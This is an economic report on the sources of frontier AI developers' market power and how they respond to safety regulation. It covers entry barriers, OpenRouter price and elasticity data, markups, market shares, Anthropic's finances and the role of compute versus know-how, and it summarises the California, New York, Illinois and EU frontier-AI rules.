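# Sources of market power among frontier AI developers and how they respond to regulation

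## What is market power, and what could give it to an AI developer?

Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the firms whose models are not far behind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under California's law for large frontier developers.

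Economists who study an industry with so few suppliers ask whether those suppliers have market power and, if so, what stops new firms from competing it away. For frontier AI, the answer also matters for safety policy, because a company's reaction to a proposed testing or auditing law depends partly on how the law would affect whatever protects the company from competitors. That protection may differ from one company to the next.

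### Market power, markups and entry barriers

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Suppose a developer's costs are half its price and it raises the price by 10%. If a third of its customers leave, its profit falls and it has little market power. If only 2% leave, its profit rises. The same test applies when a developer keeps its price but lowers quality, for example by tightening usage limits.

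The markup is the gap between the price and the cost of producing one more unit. A developer that charges $5 for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and spends $2 on chip time and electricity to produce them has a markup of $3. Markup differs from profit because the developer must also recover the upfront cost of training, so it can have a large markup and still lose money.

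High profits normally attract new firms. An entry barrier is a cost or obstacle that keeps them out despite high profits, but economists disagree about what should count as one. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) compares the two dominant definitions. Joe Bain measured barriers by how far established firms can hold prices above their lowest average cost in the long run without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that new firms must bear but established firms do not.

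The two definitions differ on whether economies of scale can be a barrier to entry. Suppose training a competitive model costs $1 billion, whether it then serves a thousand people or a hundred million. If the established firm paid that and a newcomer must pay the same, there is no barrier under Stigler's definition. There may be one under Bain's, because the newcomer would have to recover its $1 billion from a market it shares with the established firm.

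The cost of entering a market protects established firms more when it is sunk, meaning that a firm cannot get the money back by leaving. Without sunk costs, a newcomer could enter, undercut the established firm, and withdraw with its capital when prices fell. Spending on chips and data centres is only partly sunk, since their owner can rent them out or sell them, but a developer cannot recover the money it spent on a training run that produced a second-rate model.

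Schmalensee works this through in a small model. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where Q is quantity and P is price. Serving customers costs nothing, but each newcomer must first sink a sum F. A firm alone in the market charges 1/2 and takes in 1/4. If N newcomers join and every firm chooses its output independently, the price falls to 1/(N + 2) and each firm takes in 1/(N + 2)². Newcomers therefore keep arriving only while F is smaller than that amount. Two cases show what follows:

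- The established firm and the newcomer each have to sink 0.15. The established firm earns 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. A newcomer would take in 1/9, or about 0.11, and lose money, so it stays out. Stigler's definition finds no barrier, yet the monopoly price stands.
- The established firm paid nothing and each newcomer must sink 0.01. Stigler's definition finds a barrier. Seven newcomers can nevertheless enter at a profit, and the price drops from 0.50 to about 0.11.

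The outcome depends only on the newcomer's cost, not on what the established firm once paid. Schmalensee therefore prefers Bain's approach for American antitrust policy, which aims to benefit consumers. That preference would change if the aim were total welfare, which also counts profits, because each newcomer in the model pays the sunk cost again and society may get little for it. This could happen if several companies each paid for nearly identical training runs.

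The model is static and assumes that firms sell identical products, so it is a poor fit for an industry where AI models go out of date within months. Schmalensee accepts that a good definition should also count obstacles that only slow entry, but adds that economists had almost no systematic evidence on them. This gap matters for frontier AI because a rival that needs eight months to catch up faces no permanent barrier, yet the leader still gets eight months of high prices and may use the income to train its next model.

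Whether a safety rule is a barrier to entry also depends on the definition. If every developer must pay for the same audit, the audit is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, and it is a barrier in Bain's sense only if it is expensive relative to the sales a newcomer can expect. A costly rule that applied only to new firms would be a barrier in both senses.

### How developers make and sell models

A developer begins with a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a large body of text, code and images. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, write software or use tools. Costs continue after training ends because the trained network, called a model, uses chip time to produce each answer for a customer. The developer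 sells access by subscription, by the token (a word or part of a word) to businesses that build products on the model, or through cloud companies that resell it.

A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its authorised partners control, and customers see only the outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Unless the licence forbids it, another company with enough chips can then host the model and sell access to it, which leaves the original developer little say over the price. An open-weight developer therefore has to earn its money elsewhere, for instance from cloud services or advertising. Rivals can still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

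### Where a developer's market power could come from

Compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models, is the most visible potential source of market power. It protects a firm when rivals cannot get enough of it, perhaps because chipmakers have promised their output to earlier buyers or because a government restricts exports. If anyone with money can buy chips, compute is just a large expense, and whether it protects a firm depends on how much of that expense is sunk.

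Know-how is a developer's own methods and skills for getting better results from the same compute. It includes ways of selecting training data, keeping a training run stable across thousands of chips, and judging which experiments are not worth trying. A newcomer cannot buy it from a supplier, but researchers take it with them when they change jobs, and others learn some of it through publications and distillation.

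Data and customers can each bring in more of the other. People who use a model leave a record of what they wanted and where it failed. The developer may be able to train on that record, and the better model attracts more people. Customers can also be hard to win from a rival. A bank that has tested one model, built software around how it behaves and taken it through a security review will not repeat the work for a small discount. But many customers multi-home, meaning they use several suppliers' models at the same time, and they may be able to switch in an afternoon.

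Political access is a firm's ability to reach and influence officials who make, apply or waive rules or who buy its products. Unlike the other three sources of market power, it requires no technical advantage. It can be very valuable because official decisions can open or close whole markets. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a directive of 12 June 2026 in which the US government blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Contact with officials does not prove favour, though. CSIS also lists agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements give companies contact with officials, but also let the government examine the companies closely.

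Capital mostly works through the other sources of market power rather than as a separate one, since investors' money buys chips, pays researchers and subsidises low prices while a firm gains customers.

A more capable model is the lead that compute, know-how and data produce, so technical capability does not belong on the list of sources. Saying that a company is ahead "because its models are better" only restates that it is ahead. Suppose a developer has the best model because it trained on three times as many chips. A rival with equally good researchers will stay behind until it gets more chips. If the developer leads because of a better training method instead, the rival may catch up by hiring a dozen people. Test scores alone do not distinguish these cases, so they are not enough to forecast how long the lead will last.

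The source of a developer's market power also affects which laws it would want. Suppose two developers, Northern and Southern, each earn $1 billion a year in profit. Northern has long contracts for most of the advanced chips on sale. Southern has ordinary chips and an ordinary model, but officials buy from it without competitive bids and grant it exemptions that others do not get. A legislature considers requiring a yearly safety audit, with published criteria and an independent auditor, that would cost each firm $20 million. Northern could accept the audit because it would not affect its chip contracts. Southern has more to fear, because published criteria would make it harder for officials to favour it. If the legislature instead proposed that officials approve each model at their own discretion, Northern might have more to fear than Southern. Northern would strongly oppose a different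 kind of bill, such as one that made it share computing capacity with rivals.

An observer could not have told which firm was which from profit figures alone. Commercial interest also does not fully determine what a real company will do, since its managers may have sincere views about danger.

### The safety rules that apply to frontier developers

A safety rule is a legal duty, such as testing, auditing, reporting or approval before release, meant to reduce serious harm from advanced models. Its coverage threshold is the level of revenue, compute or capability above which it applies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, as has the European Union in its AI Act.

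The three state laws share a design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the California version as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets public bodies check their claims. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, and how it protects the weights from theft. The risks in question are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

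New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define risk the same way and use the same thresholds. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth as high, and CSIS notes that the EU rules also cover broader harms, such as large-scale manipulation.

| Rule | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date |
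|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" developer: also over $500 million revenue in the previous year, affiliates included | Large developers: published framework; risk summaries with each new model; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use. All frontier developers: basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
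| New York RAISE Act | Same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: yearly independent audit, yearly disclosure statement and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Disclosure statement: 1 January 2027. Framework and audit: 1 January 2028 |
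| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models in the EU. Extra duties for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can also designate smaller models | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data (lighter for some open models). Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 |

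Under the state thresholds, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. It does not have to produce a framework or, in Illinois, undergo an audit. The civil-penalty clauses name only large developers; Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives the California wording. A new laboratory inside a rich company does not get these exemptions, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

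Fines also differ more than the duties do. For a company just over the state revenue threshold, the maximum state fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and that share shrinks as the company grows. The EU maximum is 3% of revenue, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Regulators may ask for much less than either maximum.

The states differ most on audits. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York removed mandatory third-party review from their bills before enactment. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 also cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Mondaq's *California's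 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) reports that California's governor has since signed two bills on state oversight of AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. Congress could undo this by passing a law that preempts, or displaces, state laws on the same subject, and the Trump administration has asked it to.

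The thresholds may also change. A Carnegie paper by Ziosi et al. lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that.

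## How much market power do frontier developers have now?

Frontier developers can probably charge well above what it costs them to serve a customer, but their leads over rivals have tended to last only months. Outsiders cannot observe the markup because developers do not publish what an extra million tokens costs them. Economists instead look at prices, how customers respond to price changes, and how quickly customers switch when a better model appears.

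Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. It publishes each model's price and daily token use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected these figures and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which show how much each corporate customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. (Three of the four authors worked for Amazon or Microsoft, which both sell access to models.)

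Both sources have gaps. OpenRouter lists nearly every model that businesses can buy, but its customers are mainly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounts for almost half of recent use. Azure has more large, established companies among its customers, but OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used there during the study. Neither source covers subscriptions to consumer products such as ChatGPT.

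### Closed models cost more and earn most of the revenue

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025, adjusting for each model's score on a combined index of capability tests, its age, its developer and some technical features. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score (rounded to 90% in the paper). If a closed model cost $3 per million tokens, an open one with the same score would cost about $0.40.

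Most customers paid the higher price anyway. According to the paper's introduction, open models' share of OpenRouter tokens was consistently under 30%, but the paper's own data show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then returning to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and received over 95% of the revenue. Some customers chose closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Nagle and Yue estimate that average prices would have fallen by over 70% if all of those customers had switched.

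How long the premium can last depends on why customers stay. They may value qualities that the tests miss, such as reliability. They may distrust a Chinese supplier, find it costly to rebuild their software, or not know about the alternatives. A premium for better quality still reflects market power if it exceeds the extra cost of providing that quality, but it disappears once a rival catches up. A premium from switching costs can outlast the quality advantage. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations with their data.

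Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version of the first study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, using only OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the 90% price gap and the finding that the price of a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, but omits the earlier paper's results on price elasticity and multi-homing.

By mid-2026 the gap was smaller for at least one open model near the top of the rankings. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists prices from around the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column gives the total cost of running the same set of capability tests on each model.

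| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI, open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
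| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and was the slowest model in the table. Its output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many of them that the tests cost only 29% less. Comparing token prices can therefore exaggerate what a customer saves by switching to an open model.

Closed developers rarely compete by cutting the price of an existing model. In the weekly data that Demirer and colleagues collected, prices changed in 0.9% of observations for closed models and 10.5% for open models, weighted by use. Closed developers more often release a better model at the old price, which gives customers more for their money. For example, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

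### How customers respond to a price change

Economists use the price elasticity of demand to measure how readily customers leave when a seller raises its price. An elasticity of 3 means that a 1% price increase reduces the seller's sales by 3%.

The effect of price on demand is hard to estimate because better models tend to have both higher prices and more customers. Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Suppose three hosts sell the same DeepSeek model and one cuts its price by 10% while the others do not. The model is identical, so if that host's sales then grow faster than the others', the price cut is a likely reason.

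Their regression applies this idea to 32,539 daily observations. It controls for anything that affected all hosts of a model on the same day, such as a rival's launch, and for any lasting advantage one host has in selling that model. It also adjusts for speed, response delay and the length of text each host accepts. It then estimates how changes in a host's relative price relate to changes in its relative sales. The estimated elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

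The regression may mismeasure how customers respond to price. A busy host may raise its price because demand is high, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response is not a customer's decision. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that speed, accepted text length, compatibility and error handling vary materially between hosts of the same model. If a host's reliability changed at the same time as its price, the estimated effect of price could include the effect of reliability.

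### From elasticity to markup

Under certain assumptions, an elasticity reveals a seller's margin, which is the markup divided by the price. Let p be the price, c the cost of serving one more unit, and Q the quantity sold. Profit before fixed costs is (p − c) × Q. At the most profitable price, a tiny increase no longer changes profit, so the extra income from remaining customers equals the margin lost on those who leave:

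Q = (p − c) × (fall in Q per unit of price)

Dividing both sides by Q and rearranging gives the Lerner formula, named after the economist Abba Lerner:

(p − c) / p = 1 / elasticity

At an elasticity of 1.1, the margin is 1/1.1, or 91%, so a seller charging $10 would have a cost of $0.91. To see why, suppose the seller raises its price by 1%. Sales fall by 1.1%, so revenue falls by about 0.1% and serving costs fall by 1.1%. These changes leave profit unchanged only if serving costs are about one-eleventh of revenue.

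This 91% is not an estimate of the margin at OpenAI or Anthropic, for several reasons:

- **The estimate covers only open-weight models.** Cloud companies that resell a closed model nearly always charge the same price as its developer, so there are no price differences to study.
- **It describes competition between hosts.** A customer can change hosts and keep the same model. A customer who leaves Claude has to change models, which costs more, so customers of closed models may respond less to price in the short run.
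- **It captures quick reactions.** A company may ignore a price rise this week and still change supplier when it next reviews its software.
- **The formula assumes that sellers maximise current profit.** A developer that keeps its price low to win customers will have a smaller margin than the formula predicts. A developer short of chips may charge more than the formula implies, because serving one customer means turning another away.

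The result is doubtful even for the hosts. More than 20 companies host some open models, and a 91% margin would be surprising when any of them could take business by undercutting the rest. The formula is also very sensitive to the elasticity in this range. At 1.5, the top of the confidence interval, the margin is about 65%. Below 1 the formula doesn't work, because raising the price would increase revenue and reduce costs, so a profit-maximising seller would never stop raising it.

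*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, groups closed and open models by developer and tier and estimates an average elasticity of 0.78. Under the Lerner formula, that implies a margin of 128%, which is possible only if the cost of serving customers is negative. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much demand exists outside OpenRouter. When Lisk assumed a smaller total market, the elasticity rose to 1.10 and the implied margin fell to 91%.

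Another of Lisk's results hardly changed with that assumption. When one model's price rises, the percentage gain in use is about 15 times larger for other models in its group (open or closed) than for models in the other group. The main constraint on closed developers would then be competition from one another.

Market prices after the release of Kimi K3 fit this pattern. Taboga found that, among Chinese developers of open-weight models, Zhipu AI lost 35% of its market value in two days and MiniMax lost 17%. Futures contracts tied to the value of OpenAI fell by only 5%, and those tied to Anthropic by 2%. The comparison is only suggestive, because earnings reports, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran also affected markets in those days.

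### Why a comparison across models misleads

A much lower figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. It plotted each model's price against its total use and found that, along the trend line, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed developers "retain pricing power" for critical work.

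The trend line cannot support that conclusion, because it compares models that differ in quality as well as price, so it doesn't show how customers would respond if one model became cheaper. Suppose an excellent model costs $10 per million tokens and sells 100 billion tokens a month, while a weak one costs $1 and sells 110 billion. The weak model is 90% cheaper but sells only 10% more. Yet if the excellent model's price dropped to $1, its sales might triple.

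Demirer and colleagues' results show how large this error can be. The elasticity was 0.55 when they compared different models on the same date, but 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not attempt a formal analysis of causes.

### A rough estimate from open-model prices

Open-model prices can also help gauge closed developers' margins. Because many hosts compete to sell the same open model, its price should be fairly close to the cost of serving it. If a closed model with the same test score cost the same to serve, the 87% price gap would mean its developer had a margin of about 87%.

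The Lerner calculation is weak because it assumes equal costs. Closed developers generally do not disclose the size of their models, and larger models need more chip time per token. If the closed model cost four times as much to serve, the margin would still be substantial, at 48%. High markups on serving costs are therefore plausible, but the calculation does not establish them, and only the developers' internal cost data could show the actual margin.

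### How long leads last

A high markup is less valuable if it disappears when a rival releases its next model. On OpenRouter, the ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens. The same ten handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. The leading developer also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's then rose to just above 40%, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August.

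The turnover continued in 2026. According to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, xAI ranked first from September to November 2025 and then dropped out of the monthly top five. DeepSeek fell to seventh in March 2026 but was first by June, after releasing its V4 model. Google was in the top five every month.

Another sign of how closely developers compete is whether a new model draws use away from rivals' models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly gained more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost noticeable use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious loss for other models. It was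 cheaper than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time and scored higher on a programming test (73% against 60%), but Claude was still used more.

These patterns suggest that developers sell to partly separate groups of customers, which gives each developer some room to set prices. But the patterns do not prove that customers are loyal. Fradkin's method assumes that nothing else important happened around each launch, and in a fast-growing market a rival can lose potential customers without its total use falling. Demirer and colleagues also found that programmers' preference for Claude lasted only until Grok Code Fast 1 appeared.

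The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures competition differently in its 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. It counts the developers whose models offer the highest performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically held such a position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The eight include developers that lead only among cheap models, so a customer who needs the most capable model has fewer choices. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it.

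Concentration is also greater within particular kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. On OpenRouter, programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to two or three equal firms, and translation scored close to 8,000. The overall index was much lower because different developers lead in different fields.

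### Switching and multi-homing

Rates of multi-homing differ widely between groups of customers. Among Azure's corporate customers, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still relied on one model for over 90% of their use, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of other models as experimentation. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) report in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that 70% of OpenRouter accounts use models from at least two providers, and that the average account uses more than five models.

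Neither figure represents businesses in general. People join OpenRouter because they want access to many models. In the Azure data, a company that used two OpenAI models counts as using several, even though both come from the same developer. A company that bought OpenAI's models from Azure and Claude from Amazon appears to have a single supplier.

A customer that sends 90% of its use to one model is also not necessarily stuck with it. A company that has already tested a second supplier can threaten to leave, and the threat may hold the price down even if the company never carries it out. The strength of that threat depends on how much it would cost to move the 90%, which the Azure data do not show.

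Retention data suggest that users form some attachment to a model, but not a permanent one. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about the same share of those who started in June. Retention in these groups was unusually high, but most users in them had still stopped using the model. Some may have moved to a newer one from the same developer.

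### Market shares in 2026

Market shares for 2026 look very different in tokens and in dollars. Suppose open models sell 90 trillion tokens at $0.30 per million and closed models sell 10 trillion at $3. The open models have 90% of the tokens but earn $27 million, while the closed models earn $30 million.

Chinese models, many of them open-weight, now lead on OpenRouter by tokens processed. JDN reports that they took a lasting lead around 19 March 2026 and that their share was nearly two-thirds in July. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of its nine most used models were Chinese, and those six accounted for 111 trillion of the tokens. DeepSeek models held the top two places.

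American customers account for part of this shift. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from 8 February. The share peaked at 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the best American ones. For at least these customers, distrust of Chinese suppliers was not a lasting barrier.

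The ranking by spending has changed less. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time that year. Anthropic had therefore stayed ahead of Google in spending through months when DeepSeek led in tokens. Taboga found that even as Chinese models grew, the absolute use of closed models kept rising in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025.

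OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handled about 2% of the world's tokens in spring 2026, roughly 100 trillion a month, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, and JDN suggests this is why OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter. Customers who buy directly probably switch less readily than OpenRouter's, so the platform's figures likely overstate how fast shares shift in the rest of the market. The OECD notes that data on shares of the full market are hard to get.

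### Large revenues and large losses

If frontier developers had strong and secure market power, we might expect them to earn high profits. Anthropic's share listing documents show rapid growth but heavy spending. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, leaving an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion.

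Anthropic's revenue then reached about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Its net loss in the same period was $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. Anthropic did not spend that money on running the business, so the loss is a poor measure of whether it makes money from its customers.

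Anthropic's 2025 loss does not rule out a high markup either, because its compute bill covers both training new models and serving customers. The published totals are compatible with a quarter of the bill, about $1.8 billion, going to serving customers, which would leave a margin of 60% of sales after that cost. They are also compatible with two-thirds, in which case Anthropic lost money on its sales even before paying for research.

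Training costs still matter for judging market power over a longer period. A developer that had to spend its whole markup on the next model to keep its customers would have power over price but no lasting excess profit. Developers would then compete by spending on new models instead of cutting prices. Investors seem to expect lasting excess profit. Khaleej Times reports that some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, far more than its current earnings could justify.

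Anthropic's large customers have bargaining power. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue and that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to $518 billion of spending on computing that it largely cannot cancel. Its biggest customers can therefore leave far more easily than Anthropic can cut its costs, which limits how much it can charge them.

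## Does the lead come from compute or from know-how?

Compute explains most of the improvement in the best AI models between 2022 and 2025, but much less of the gap between frontier developers. In 2026, open-weight developers with a tenth or less of the leaders' compute have usually matched a leading model within about seven months of its release, partly by copying the leaders' methods and training on their models' outputs.

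### Separating compute from know-how in test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered data on 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six, a standard approximation. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

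log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It is 0 at a score of 50%, 1.4 at 80% and 2.2 at 90%. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- The coefficient b is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. The estimate is 0.79.
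- The period effect is the advantage of newer models over those of 2022–23 with the same compute and the same kind of developer. It captures methods that spread through the whole industry.
- The developer effect is the advantage of one company's models over those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. It covers know-how, but also better training data and the use of a stronger model as a teacher.
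- The remainder is whatever is particular to one model. It also absorbs errors in the data and any change in a company's methods over time, because the developer effect is a single fixed number for each company.

Dividing an effect by b, which is 0.789, converts it into factors of ten of compute. The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.692, and 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877. Because of shared progress, a developer in early 2023 would have needed 10^0.877, or 7.5, times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

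By the same conversion, companies differ widely in how much they get from their compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9 times, but both are too imprecise to rule out no advantage.

Models from the same company also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. With developer and period held constant, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this spread probably comes from specialised models and errors in the compute figures. But the spread also suggests that good methods don't guarantee that every training run goes well.

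To see what drives frontier performance, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). They also compared the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer to reach 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
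|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The paper estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that this difference alone more than accounts for GPT-4.5's higher score. Under this method, compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the paper summarises as 80–90% at the frontier.

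Know-how mattered much more for small models. Minitron 4B needed only a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute, and shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the difference. Smaller models also cost less to serve, so a developer that can fit a given ability into a smaller model than its rivals can charge the same price and earn a higher markup.

### Why one frontier developer leads another

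The 80–90% figure does not mean that compute decides which company leads. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁷ operations, and one scores 85% while the other scores 80%. The regression would attribute most of each score to compute, because both developers used over a thousand times more than Meta used for Llama 2 70B. But compute would explain none of the five-point gap between the two models.

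Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers, which addresses the question more directly. The coefficient on compute, b, falls to 0.47, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 80% only to about 86%. Compute, period and developer together explain 61% of the variation in scores, and the rest is specific to individual models.

The developer effects in this group, converted into compute, differ by at most a factor of three among xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. By this measure, OpenAI is about four times as efficient as Google and about 31 times as efficient as Meta. On these numbers, know-how separates the leading closed developers from Meta much more clearly than from each other.

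Even the larger of these differences are uncertain, because closed developers rarely publish their training compute. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that these are highly uncertain. If xAI used a third of the compute they assume, its efficiency would be three times as high. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of compute in the table above would drop from 2.9 to 2.1.

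The compute figures for open-weight models can be wrong too. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 operations, about 19 times the figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. This is probably because the paper's formula counts all of the model's weights, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of them for each token.

That discrepancy weakens the paper's main check on its results. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with LifeArchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best recent model, and compute still contributed the most to progress since Llama 2, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared methods. Using Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V3 and changing nothing else would reduce the contribution of compute to about 0.5.

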